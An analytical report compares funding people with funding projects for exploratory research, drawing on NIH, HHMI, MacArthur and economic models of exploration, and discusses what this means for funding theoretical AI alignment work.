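# Funding people rather than projects for exploratory research, and what it means for theoretical AI alignment

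## What separates funding a person from funding a project?

In person-based funding, the funder evaluates a researcher, funds them for some years, and lets them change problems without asking. In project funding, the funder evaluates a written proposal and pays for the work in it. Milestone-driven funding is a stricter kind of project funding, in which the next payment depends on reaching a stated result by a stated date.

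Project funding dominates public biomedical science. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $35.3 billion in grants in fiscal year 2025, of which $20.8 billion went to its standard project grant, the R01, and close equivalents, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The usual counter-example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that appoints scientists for long, renewable terms under the motto "people, not projects". In *Written Testimony of Gerald M. Rubin, Ph.D* (2009), Rubin, then an HHMI vice president, urged federal agencies to spend more of their money on scientists with strong records, whatever those scientists proposed to study. Economists have since found that HHMI investigators outperform comparable NIH grantees, though how much of the gap the funding caused is open to dispute.

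The choice matters most for exploratory research, where the approach is untested and nobody knows in advance what the result or the best next step will be, yet applicants must specify both in a grant proposal. Theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is largely exploratory, and its funders have tried both grants to individuals and programmes with milestones.

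### The parts of an award

"People, not projects" combines several decisions that a funder can make separately: whether to choose based on the person or the plan, how long the funding lasts, what the recipient must deliver, who reviews the work and when, what happens if the work disappoints, and whether the researcher may use the money for a different problem.

One difference is how funders select applicants. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* describes the grant as support for "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project". Reviewers score the importance of the proposed research and, separately, its rigour and feasibility. Under the current NIH announcement, they don't score the investigator separately, and consider only whether the person has the training and expertise for the proposed work. An HHMI candidate submits a CV and a research summary of about 3,000 words. Sample R01 applications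 run to more than five times that length, as José Luis Ricón points out on his blog Nintil. HHMI's calls for applications also don't specify themes, as its then chief scientific officer, David Clapham, explained in *How a Massive Science Funder Gives Biomedical Researchers Leeway to Work*.

The amount and length of funding differ too. An R01 lasts at most five years, and in fiscal 2025 NIH paid an average of $664,005 per R01-equivalent award. That year 13.0% of applications succeeded, down from 18.7% a year earlier. HHMI appoints investigators for seven years (five until about 2018) and supports each with roughly $11 million over that term, according to Harvard Medical School, or about $1.6 million a year including salary and equipment. The comparison is rough because some R01 payments in 2025 covered several years at once and many HHMI investigators also hold R01s.

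According to incentive theory, what happens to people after they fail plays a large part in whether they try anything new, but it gets less attention than freedom does. An R01 holder who wants more time has to compete again, with odds that Ricón puts at upwards of 30%. By his figures, HHMI renews more than 80% of its investigators. HHMI's scientific leadership makes the decision on the advice of a panel of distinguished scientists, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, those who fail the review get two more years of full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget so that they can look for other support. A new investigator can therefore normally count on nine years of funding, even if HHMI decides not to renew it.

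The last decision, whether the money may move to another problem, defines person-based funding in this report. An R01 holder may change methods but, under NIH's *8.1.2 Prior Approval Requirements*, needs NIH's written consent before changing the project's direction, aims or objectives. Possible signs of such a change include new specific aims, a different animal model, a shift from one disease to another, and the use of a new technology.

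HHMI's favourite stories are about such changes. Roderick MacKinnon ran a successful Harvard laboratory that studied ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through cell membranes. To find the structure of the potassium channel, he taught himself X-ray crystallography and moved to Rockefeller University, where HHMI appointed him in 1997. He published the structure in 1998 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2003. Rubin told Congress this story to promote HHMI, so it shouldn't be read as a representative case, but it illustrates the freedom HHMI offers. A scientist making the same switch on an R01 grant today would at least have to work out whether to ask permission.

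The MacArthur Fellowship goes further. It pays each fellow $800,000 in equal quarterly instalments over five years, expects no products or reports, and does not evaluate the fellow's creativity during the term. Nobody can apply; anonymous nominators put names forward, and a committee usually picks 20 to 30 people a year across the arts, sciences and public life. The MacArthur Foundation reasons that talented and self-directed people are best placed to decide how to spend their own time and resources (*MacArthur Fellows*).

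Alignment has also relied on much smaller, short grants to independent researchers, who work on grants or savings without a post at a university, company or institute. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund in the effective altruism movement, made such grants for years. Its *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday* reproduced the application form, which suggested spending a few months on an open problem in AI alignment or strategy and producing "a few blog posts or videos". The suggested grants were between $10,000 and $100,000. That fund is now closing. EA Funds, which hosted it, has launched a Transformative AI Fund that takes applications from individuals as well as organisations, typically for less than $150,000, and expects most of its grants to return little or nothing.

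Milestone contracts have no standard form, since each programme writes its own. Their common feature is the link between payment and a dated result.

| | R01 | HHMI investigatorship | MacArthur Fellowship | Short grant to an independent researcher | Milestone contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected on** | Detailed plan, plus fitness to carry it out | Record and a broad research summary | Creativity and record, by nomination only | Open application | Plan with dated results |
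| **Money** | $664,005 per award in fiscal 2025, on average | About $11 million per term | $800,000 | Typically under $150,000 | Varies by contract |
| **Length** | Up to 5 years | 7 years, renewable indefinitely | 5 years | No standard term; a few months in the older fund's example | Varies by contract |
| **Required output** | Annual and final progress reports | No fixed product, but a record to show at review | None | No general rule; a few posts or videos in the older fund's example | The stated results |
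| **Review** | Peer review before the award; annual reports after it | Scientific review for each renewal | None during the term | Fund staff, before the award | Funder, at each milestone |
| **After failure** | Money ends unless the scientist wins a new competition; NIH can stop earlier for poor performance | Two more years of salary and laboratory budget | Payments continue to the end of the term | Fund expects most grants to yield little | Payment stops |
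| **Move to another problem?** | Methods yes, aims only with NIH's consent | Yes | Yes | No rule in the launch announcement | Only by changing the contract |
| **Terms from** | NIH | HHMI | MacArthur Foundation | EA Funds | No standard terms |

### Two idealised extremes, and the mixtures between them

On Nintil, Ricón argues that the familiar examples are less clear-cut than the slogan suggests, and proposes thinking about two extremes that hardly any funder practises. At the "fund projects" extreme, a scientist proposes well-defined work that everyone roughly knows to be achievable. The work has a deliverable and perhaps milestones, and the funder ends the project if it misses its goals. At the "fund people" extreme, the scientist in effect has lifetime tenure with a research budget. They get every assistant and instrument they need without paperwork or further review, and the money continues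 regardless of what they study or publish.

A milestone contract comes close to the first extreme. Ricón has to look outside grantmaking for an example of the second. Alfred Loomis made a fortune on Wall Street and spent it on one of the best-equipped laboratories in the United States, for his own use. University tenure falls short of the second extreme because it pays only a salary (for nine months of the year in the United States), and professors must still win grants for materials and assistants.

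Real programmes sit in between, partly because every funder must decide when to stop. If it can withdraw support at any moment, nobody will start work that takes years to look promising, but if it can never withdraw support, it may pay indefinitely for nothing. The standard compromise, which NIH and HHMI both use, is a fixed term followed by a review. Funders also mix judgements of people with judgements of plans. An NIH panel that is swayed by an applicant's reputation is partly funding a person, and HHMI would be partly funding a project if it turned down a gifted scientist whose plans it thought uninteresting. Ricón guesses that NIH is 80% projects and 20% people, while HHMI is 70% people and 30% projects.

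Recipients mix the two kinds of funding themselves. R01 applicants have often finished part of the work before they propose it, and they spend some of the award on other things. HHMI investigators still apply for project grants. Feng Zhang, for example, whom HHMI appointed in 2018, won R01s in 2019 and 2020.

Ranking awards on a single line from projects to people is still a simplification, because an award can be generous in one respect and restrictive in another. MacArthur gives more freedom than HHMI but about a tenth as much money per year, which would support a theorist comfortably but cover very little of a biology laboratory's costs. The short alignment grant requires little reporting, but a researcher with six months of money has little time to abandon a bad idea and start on a better one.

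### Capecchi's 1980 application

Advocates of person-based funding most readily cite a case in which a scientist treated a project grant as if it were person-based. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, sent NIH an application that covered several sets of experiments. One set tested whether gene targeting could work in mammalian cells, meaning whether an altered piece of DNA put into a cell could find the matching sequence in the cell's own genome and replace it. Reviewers thought the new DNA had very little chance of ever finding its match. They judged the gene-targeting experiments "not worthy of pursuit", though according to the University of Utah their doubts were limited to that part of the proposal.

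Capecchi did the experiments anyway, using money diverted from his other projects. According to the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41*, he risked losing all his research funding if they failed. When he resubmitted the proposal four years later, the reviewers approved it and, according to the University of Utah, added, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies. By then he was an HHMI investigator (HHMI, 2007).

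People tend to draw too much from Capecchi's story. The reviewers were wrong about the experiment, but NIH money still paid for it, so the project grant was flexible enough in practice for a determined scientist to follow his own judgement. He had something like an HHMI investigator's freedom, but no protection if he turned out to be wrong, such as HHMI's phase-out funding. A second group, led by Smithies, achieved gene targeting independently, so the field would probably have got there without Capecchi's gamble. And nobody has counted the scientists who quietly moved grant money into a long shot and got nothing.

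He could probably do the same now. NIH's rules require its consent to replace approved aims with rejected ones, but the grant recipient makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant. The budget test is whether spending in a single category, such as salaries or equipment, shifts by 25% or more of total costs. A laboratory that put the same people and supplies to work on a different aim might never reach that threshold. A scientist who did this would still need results to show at renewal.

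### Theoretical alignment research as something to fund

Theoretical alignment researchers work with concepts and mathematics, while other alignment researchers run experiments on trained models. Individuals and small teams do most of the theoretical work. One question they study is how to design an AI agent that lets its operators switch it off or change its goals, even though staying on would help it pursue almost any goal. Another is how to get a neural network to report what it has inferred about the world when a false report would look just as good to the people grading it. A more abstract question is what rational choice means for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and too small to model all of it, since textbook decision theory treats the agent as outside that world.

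Theoretical alignment research appeals to funders because it is cheap. The main cost is a salary, so an award that a biologist would spend on equipment can buy a theorist years of time, and a mistaken bet on one person loses relatively little. Judging the work is much harder. Few people understand a given line of research well enough to assess it, and many of those either work on it themselves or favour a rival approach. There is also no agreed measure of progress. A mathematician can check a proof, but whether the theorem has any bearing on real AI systems may stay in dispute long after the grant has ended. Theorists also often find midway that their original question was badly posed and restate it, and the better question may be the most valuable thing they produce. On an R01 that could count as a change of aims, and under a milestone contract it could look like a missed deadline. This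 need to change the question favours funding the person, but the shortage of judges and measures makes it harder to know which person to fund, since HHMI and MacArthur both rely on a visible record and on experts who can assess it.

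## Why might time and freedom lead researchers to explore?

A researcher who has mastered a method can keep getting results from it, while a new approach may yield nothing for years. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) described this as a choice between exploitation (refinement, efficiency and implementation) and exploration (search, experimentation and risk-taking). Both compete for the same scarce time and money.

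March argued that organisations drift towards exploitation without anyone deciding to. The returns from exploitation come sooner, are more certain, and are easier to trace to their cause. Practice also makes people better at what they already do, which raises the reward for doing it again. A new method then looks worse, even if it would be better after the same amount of practice. A biologist with a productive technique would feel this pull even without a funder, and a funder that judges people on their last few years of output strengthens it. Economists have since studied which terms of employment or funding would offset it.

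### Rewarding results that are hard to measure

Research results depend heavily on luck. In the model in *Agency Costs and Innovation* (Holmström, 1988), a funder can't see how hard a researcher works, only the result, which is effort plus random noise. Paying for results encourages effort, but it also exposes the researcher to bad luck, and a risk-averse researcher wants extra pay for bearing that risk. The best share of the result to pay out is 1/(1 + rkσ²), where r is the researcher's aversion to risk, k is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If rk equals 1, the share is 100% when there is no noise, 50% when the variance is 1, and 20% when it is 4. Innovative projects have erratic results, so researchers' pay for them should depend only weakly on results.

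This argument supports tolerating failure, but not leaving researchers alone. In Holmström's model, a funder that weakens the reward for output should monitor the work more closely to compensate, though he warns that funders often can't use monitoring as effectively as the model assumes. A funder can also encourage effort without paying for results by limiting what else researchers may do with their time. HHMI does something like this. According to Nintil, it requires investigators to spend 75% of their time on research.

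Strong rewards for the measurable part of a job also draw attention away from the rest. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2018) said that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". Holmström and Milgrom (1991) mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A researcher whose funder counts papers can raise the count without cheating, by writing more papers on familiar questions.

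### Manso's model of exploration

In Holmström's model, the researcher chooses how hard to work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) adds a choice of what to try. The model has two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period, the researcher can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown one. The new method initially looks worse than the conventional one, but a single success would make it look better. Exploring means trying the new method in the first period, then keeping it after a success or returning to the conventional one after a failure.

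For example, suppose the conventional method works half the time, while the new one either always works or never does. Using the conventional method twice gives one success on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the conventional one if it fails, does better if the new method has more than a one in three chance of working. Exploring can therefore be worthwhile even when the first attempt is more likely to fail than the conventional method. With a third period the threshold drops to one in four, because the researcher has longer to use a discovery. This is the simplest reason why time favours exploration, and it applies even to researchers who need no incentive.

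Incentives matter because the funder sees whether a researcher succeeds but not which method they used. If the funder rewards an early success, the researcher will use the conventional method, which is more likely to produce one. Manso shows that the cheapest contract that leads people to explore pays nothing for an early success by itself. It pays for two successes in a row, and for a success after a failure so that someone who failed at first keeps working. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is much more likely to fail than the conventional one, the contract may even pay for an early failure, because failure is then the best available evidence that the researcher tried something new.

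All this requires the funder to commit in advance. Manso finds that a series of short contracts works as well as a long one for exploitation, but always does worse for exploration and sometimes can't produce it at all. Under a short contract, the funder has to pay whatever is owed after the first period. A bonus for early success rewards using the conventional method, and a bonus for early failure rewards doing nothing.

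If the funder can judge the work better than the researchers can, it must also tell them how the work is going, so they know when to give up on the new method. In the model, this feedback carries no penalty. Frequent reviews can therefore help exploration, as long as funding doesn't depend on them the way it does under milestone-driven funding.

Manso lists job security among the essentials for innovation, but his formal result on dismissal depends on what researchers are tempted to do instead of exploring. The threat of dismissal discourages both shirking and exploring. The funder should therefore dismiss people more readily than it otherwise would if the main danger is that they will do nothing, and keep people it would otherwise let go if the main danger is that they will play safe. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of a commitment to keep people. The case for secure awards thus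 assumes that researchers are more tempted by safe papers than by idleness. That seems right for the scientists HHMI selects, who have long records of hard work, but it's less obvious for an applicant the funder barely knows.

### A worked example with grant terms

Suppose a safe approach yields 1 unit of results per grant term. A new approach yields nothing in its first term, while the researcher finds out whether it works. It has a 20% chance of working, and if it does, it yields 4 units in every later term. Otherwise the researcher goes back to the safe approach.

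If the funder continues support after a failure, each term after the first yields 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 units on average. Over n terms, exploring yields 1.6(n−1) and the safe approach yields n, so exploring is better if there are at least three terms. If failure ends the funding, the researcher gets nothing in the 80% of cases where the new approach fails. Exploring then yields 0.8(n−1) on average, which is always less than n.

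| Number of terms | Safe approach | Exploring, failure forgiven | Exploring, failure ends funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.4 | 7.2 |

More time doesn't make exploring more worthwhile for a researcher who can lose their funding by failing, because they also have more to lose. If failure ends the funding, exploring is worthwhile only when the new approach has more than a 25% chance of working, no matter how many terms remain. If failure is forgiven and the researcher has ten terms, exploring is worthwhile when that chance is above about 4%.

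In this example, the funder loses little by forgiving failure. A researcher who fails goes back to producing 1 unit per term, as much as a replacement doing safe work would produce. Even with a forgiving funder, the researcher still drops the new approach after one term in four cases out of five. Exploring is a bad bet here only if failure threatens the researcher's support, not just the project.

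The example also favors the strict funder by assuming that the funder can tell after one term whether the new approach works. Researchers who explore produce no output in that term, whether or not the approach works. A funder that looked only at output would dismiss all of them, including those about to succeed.

A payment after dismissal, such as HHMI's two-year phase-out, can substitute for continued support. To make exploring worthwhile over three terms, the payment would have to be worth at least 1.75 units, almost as much as the 2 units the researcher would have produced by staying. Over five terms, it would have to be worth 2.25 units, compared with 4 for staying.

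### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School with 379 participants. Each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The most profitable location was the school, but customers there wanted a sweeter, cheaper drink, so anyone who moved without changing the recipe and price did badly at first.

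The first three groups had about 50 people each and differed only in how they were paid. One received a fixed wage, and another half of all profits. The third received half of the profits from the last ten periods only, so early failures did not reduce their pay. By the final period, about 80% of the third group were selling at the school, compared with 60% of the group on a fixed wage and 40% of the group paid half of all profits.

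People on performance pay mostly kept adjusting the old manager's recipe. In the first ten periods, they chose a location outside the business district 51% of the time, compared with 82% for those on the exploration contract. The fixed-wage group could also explore without losing pay, but they put less work into it. Only 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% on the exploration contract. Some explored well purely out of interest, but on average freedom with a later reward worked better than freedom alone.

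Two further groups had the exploration contract, but the game would end after ten periods for anyone who had earned less than 800 francs, the experiment's currency. Participants could reach that figure without exploring, so the safe choice protected them, as it does in the worked example. The share of early choices outside the business district was 82% under the exploration contract alone and 47% when the threat of dismissal was added. It was 59% in the group that faced the same threat but would receive 250 francs if dismissed, a payment Ederer and Manso compare to an executive's golden parachute.

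Among participants whose games did not end early, 45% of those under the plain threat finished at the school, compared with 65% of those with the parachute. When Ederer and Manso instead counted everyone's location after ten periods, the threat still reduced discovery, but the parachute's benefit was no longer statistically significant.

Participants might also have read their contract as a hint about the best strategy. To test this, 70 people were shown both the exploration contract and standard performance pay, then rolled a die to find out which they would get. The gap remained, with 69% of those who rolled the exploration contract finishing at the school, against 39% of those who rolled performance pay.

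A second experiment, with 30 people in Los Angeles, shows that tolerance can backfire when people are free to explore but have nothing promising to try. Participants could prospect for gold on a mountain that paid half the time, try a new mountain that was either always rich or always barren, or stay at home. When the new mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 explored it under the exploration contract, compared with 9 under performance pay. When the chance was just 5%, 17 of the 30 on the exploration contract stayed at home for the unpaid first period, which is the shirking problem in Manso's model. The employer's expected profit in that case was 59 units, against 76 under performance pay.

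The lemonade-stand experiment is good evidence that contract terms can change what people try, because it assigned contracts at random. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in science. A session lasted about an hour, the experimenters had hidden a better location for people to find, and everyone learned their exact profit after every period. Researchers rarely get feedback that clear, and the experiment doesn't test Holmström's point about noisy results. The AEA RCT Registry lists *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* as ongoing and due to end in April 2026. It repeats the three basic pay schemes but doesn't include dismissal. For working scientists, the nearest test is the comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH grantees.

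### Control of the agenda

In Manso's model, the funder wants exploration and sets the rewards to encourage it. Person-based funding also lets researchers choose their own problems. The economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein gave a reason for allowing this in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008), though it differs from the one advocates of scientific freedom usually give.

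In one model, an idea must pass through several stages of research before it is worth anything. A firm can direct its scientists to the next stage, but scientists like choosing their own problems and want higher pay to give up that choice. A university lets them choose and pays them less, knowing that some will work on something else. This cheaper, unfocused research is better value when an idea is many stages from completion and will probably fail at one of them. Paying for focus makes sense once the idea is nearly finished.

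Freedom makes early work cheap enough to be worth funding because these scientists accept lower pay in return, even though they advance a given idea less reliably. The saving depends on a credible promise, since they wouldn't accept lower pay for freedom that their employer might take back next year.

March's 1991 paper contains a different argument, about what freedom does for a whole group. He simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The organisation had an official view, which moved towards the beliefs of members whose beliefs were more accurate, while members gradually adopted the official view. Conforming usually helped the individual, because the official view was more accurate than the average member's. But the official view could improve only by drawing on members who disagreed with it. It ended up most accurate when it moved quickly towards the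 better-informed members' beliefs and members were slow to conform.

A simulation can't show how strong this effect is in a real field. But it suggests that a funder benefits from researchers who are slow to adopt the prevailing view, even though many of them will be wrong.

### The case for stopping early

There is also a serious argument for funders to be less patient. In a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which Ricón discusses on Nintil, funders get the most breakthroughs by funding many projects and stopping those that don't soon show promise.

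Stopping unpromising projects early could lead to more breakthroughs by freeing money to start others. Suppose a project costs 1 unit to start and another 4 to finish. One in five looks promising after the first stage, and half of the promising ones become breakthroughs if finished, while none of the others do. A funder with 90 units that commits to finishing every project can back 18 and expect 1.8 breakthroughs. A funder that stops the unpromising ones after the first stage spends an average of 1.8 units per project, so it can start 50 and expect 5 breakthroughs.

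Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2017) identified another drawback of patience in a model of investors. An investor who promises to tolerate early failure must ask for a larger share of the company in return, and the extra share grows the more radical the project is. Patient investors therefore back less radical projects, and the most radical ones can get money only from investors who are free to stop funding them. In the example above, a breakthrough would have to be worth 50 units for the committed funder to break even, but only 18 for the funder that can stop. A commitment that encourages researchers to take risks once they are funded can thus make the funder more cautious in choosing what to fund.

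Ricón replies that researchers devise proposals according to what they expect to get funded, so a funder known for stopping projects early will receive fewer slow, ambitious ones. He is surely right about the direction of the effect, but it would have to be large to outweigh the benefit of stopping early. In the example, if costs stayed the same, the funder that stops early would lose its advantage only if the chance of a breakthrough per project fell from 10% to below 3.6%.

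The best direct evidence suggests that longer grants have only a small effect on the strategies researchers choose. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at 150 major US research institutions and offered each a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Realistic changes to a grant, of around 15% to 30%, moved the probability of choosing a given strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

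These answers were about hypothetical grants, and the survey varied money and time but not what would happen after a failure. The result for tenured professors still fits the worked example, in which extra terms encourage exploration only if the researcher can survive a failure. It also suggests that a somewhat longer grant would do little to encourage independent researchers to explore more, since they have no job to fall back on.

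Vilkkumaa and colleagues argue for stopping projects, while Manso argues for patience with people, so their arguments are partly about different things. In a laboratory science, a funder can often close a project and save the money for its equipment and staff while still supporting the scientist. That is harder with theorists, because their main cost is their salary. Dropping a theorist's project frees their time for a better idea but saves almost no money. To fund many more theorists by stopping early, a funder has to end support for some of them, and the threat of losing support makes exploring unattractive.

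## What did the comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with NIH grantees find?

The best-known evidence for funding people rather than projects comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists of similar standing and estimated that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled the number of papers a scientist had in the most cited 1%. They treated HHMI's terms as close to those that encourage exploration in Manso's model, and NIH's short review cycles and strict renewals as the opposite.

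The estimate became well known outside economics. In an essay calling for a "new science of progress", Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen wrote that HHMI's grants made scientists 96% more likely to produce breakthrough work. They added that if the finding held up, present funding was probably far from optimal. The 96% is actually a rise in the number of highly cited papers, not in a scientist's chance of a breakthrough. Ricón, who quotes the essay on Nintil, found more than 400 citations of the study by the end of 2020 but no attempt to find flaws in it, so he looked for them himself.

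His main worry is that HHMI picks exceptional scientists. It also gives them money, time, freedom and prestige all at once, and any of these could raise their output.

### The scientists in the comparison

The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because these cohorts are old, their papers had time to collect citations, but the results describe HHMI and NIH as they were a generation ago.

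Scientists couldn't apply to HHMI in those years, and each university could nominate only a few. HHMI's judges looked for signs that nominees had become independent of their mentors, above all a high-impact paper without the mentor's name on it. They also treated NIH grants as a sign that a nominee could manage a laboratory, so most of the HHMI group had already done well under project funding.

Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. These prize winners are a much better comparison group than average R01 holders, because the panels that award the prizes are similar to those that choose HHMI investigators and often share members with them.

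The prize winners still had weaker records on average than the HHMI investigators. Ricón calculated the ratios below from the averages in the paper, before any statistical adjustment. A ratio of 2 means that the HHMI average was twice the control average.

| HHMI average divided by control average | Before appointment | Over the career |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Publications in the most cited 5% | 1.76 | 2.05 |
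| Publications in the most cited 1% | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| Early-career prize winners trained | not given | 4.96 |
| Nobel Prizes | not given | 4.66 |

The HHMI investigators were therefore well ahead before HHMI funded them, and their lead grew afterwards. It grew by more than the right-hand column shows, because career totals include papers from before the appointment.

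The groups also differed at the extremes in ways the averages don't show. Every HHMI investigator had at least one paper in the most cited 5% before appointment, while some controls had none. Over their careers, the average HHMI investigator published about 21 papers in the top 1%, compared with about 8 for the average control. The most successful HHMI investigator had 144 such papers and the most successful control had 38, even though the control group was more than five times as large. Ricón doubts that any statistical correction can make two such groups comparable.

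### How the study adjusted for the head start

Azoulay and colleagues made two adjustments. The first, propensity-score weighting, gives more weight to the controls who looked most like HHMI appointees. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from career age, sex, degree, type of laboratory, total R01 funding, and number of high-impact papers as last author (in the life sciences, usually the head of the laboratory). In the usual version of this method, a control's weight is the estimated chance of appointment divided by the chance of no appointment, so a control with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance.

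The second adjustment, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose HHMI investigators go from 2 top papers every five years to 5, while the controls go from 1 to 2. The HHMI group's output has grown 2.5-fold and the controls' 2-fold, so the estimated effect of HHMI is a 25% increase. This removes any fixed difference in talent, because each scientist is compared with their own earlier record. The method assumes that, without HHMI, both groups' output would have grown at the same rate.

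The preferred estimate combines the two adjustments by comparing changes and giving more weight to the controls whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI investigators. Neither adjustment accounts for any signs that a scientist was about to do better work if HHMI's judges could see them and the economists could not.

### Hits, flops and newer topics

By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators were also more likely than the NIH grantees to surpass their own earlier work.

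HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops than the controls. Azoulay and colleagues counted a later paper as a flop if it was cited less than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment, adjusted for that earlier paper's age.

This result is a large part of the causal argument. If the funder had merely picked the most talented people, we would expect their papers to be better overall, with fewer duds, whereas exploration should produce more highly cited papers and more rarely cited ones. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes two other studies with that pattern. Wang and colleagues found that papers combining references from journals nobody had cited together before were more likely to become highly cited, and also more likely to get few citations or none. Foster and colleagues found the same mixture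 of high impact and failure in studies of previously unexplored chemical relationships.

The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear. If a scientist publishes 39% more papers and 35% more flops, the share of papers that flop hardly changes (it falls by about 3%, if the two estimates are comparable). Ricón lists a higher fraction of poorly cited work among the findings, but the 35% is an increase in the number of flops. The share of papers in the top 1% rises by about 40%. If these scientists were simply better, one would expect their share of flops to fall, so it is still a little odd that it hardly changes. But a laboratory that did more of everything would also publish about 35% more flops, without taking more risks.

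Azoulay and colleagues also used the topics of papers to measure exploration. The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with terms from a standard list, the Medical Subject Headings. The date a term joined the list gives the idea's rough age, and comparing a scientist's earlier and later terms shows how much their topics changed. HHMI investigators used newer terms than the controls and changed terms more after their appointment. In the unadjusted averages, their later terms overlapped with their earlier ones about 18% less than the controls' did.

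The effect on the age of the terms is small. It isn't statistically significant in the plain difference-in-differences estimate, and the other estimates put it at around 0.027. This coefficient isn't in years. If it expresses a proportional change, as the estimates for publications do, the terms were a little under 3% newer, which is still a small change of direction. Ricón reads the coefficient as 0.027 years, or about ten days, and calls it negligible, but a 3% change would be more than ten days.

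The last measure was the range of journals that cited a scientist's work. After their appointment, HHMI investigators were cited by a wider range of journals, relative both to the controls and to their own past. This difference appears only after statistical adjustment, since the two groups' unadjusted averages are about equal both before the appointment and over the career.

The change in topics is probably the better sign of exploration, because the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work usually has. Franzoni and Veugelers cite work by Hill and colleagues on this "pivot penalty". HHMI investigators moved further than the controls and still had more hits. Either HHMI supported them through the difficult early stage of a new topic, or it had chosen people who were unusually good at changing topics.

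### Did HHMI pick scientists who were about to pull ahead?

Azoulay and colleagues asked senior HHMI administrators what made an appointment more likely, and used the answers to build their model of selection. Ricón thinks no one could guess from data like these who became an HHMI investigator. You would at least want to read some of the candidates' papers, and preferably meet them and visit their laboratories. HHMI interviews its candidates in the later stages, when it can learn what a scientist plans to do next.

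He adds that the model explains only 16% of the variance in who was chosen, but that figure is the pseudo-R² of a logit model, not a share of variance. Pseudo-R² measures how much better the model fits than a guess based only on the overall appointment rate, and low values are normal even for useful models.

A poor fit is a problem only if the unexplained part of HHMI's choices also predicts good work later. Ricón guesses that it does, and he's probably right, because HHMI would have little reason to interview people if it learned nothing from the interviews. If HHMI had instead drawn lots among equally good nominees, no model could have predicted its choices, and the comparison would have been excellent. A near-perfect fit would have been more worrying than a poor one, because few controls would then have resembled the appointees.

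The paper considers a specific version of this objection, that the judges might have recognised scientists who were "itching to branch out" before it showed in their papers. It can't rule this out, but gives two reasons for doubt. First, before the appointment, the two groups were very similar in the novelty of their topics and the breadth of journals citing their work. Second, the same sort of people choose early-career prize winners, so HHMI's judges are unlikely to have been better than the prize judges at spotting such scientists.

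The first reason is somewhat persuasive, though a person's past topics may reveal little about a later change of topic. The second is weaker because HHMI's judges saw candidates later in their careers, when there was more work to assess. They could therefore have chosen better than the prize committees without being more skilled.

Matching people on past success also creates a statistical problem, which Ricón compares to picking fund managers. Among the funds with the best returns over the last five years, some have good managers and others were lucky, but their records look the same. If someone who knows which managers are good picks a few of them, those few will keep doing well, while the other funds' returns will fall on average.

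Selection of this kind could account for a large gap, though it would have to be quite extreme to produce the headline figure by itself. Suppose the best scientists reliably produce two top papers every five years, while good scientists average one but sometimes produce two by luck. HHMI picks only the best, and the study matches them with controls who have also just produced two. If half of those controls were lucky, the control group will average 1.5 in the next five years, and the HHMI group will be 33% ahead even if the appointment did nothing. A gap of 43% would require 60% of the controls to have been lucky, and a gap of 96% would require nearly all of them. Less luck would be needed if the best scientists were more than twice as productive as the good ones.

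Ricón sees some support for this explanation in the paper's graph of output over time. HHMI investigators' output of top papers seems to be trending upward, while the trend is less clear in the control group. The controls' output of top papers then falls, and the paper doesn't explain why. Because the method compares the two groups, a fall among the controls raises the estimated effect of HHMI funding. If the controls' output dropped by 30% while the HHMI investigators' output stayed level, the estimated effect would be 43%.

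The plain difference-in-differences estimate for papers in the top 1%, without the weighting, is also 43%. This estimate is more prone than the weighted one to bias from trends that began before the appointment, because it compares HHMI investigators with controls whose careers may already have been on a different path. The weighting is meant to reduce that problem. Ricón has this backwards when he prefers the 43% to the 96% on the grounds that the authors admit the weighted estimate is more prone to such bias.

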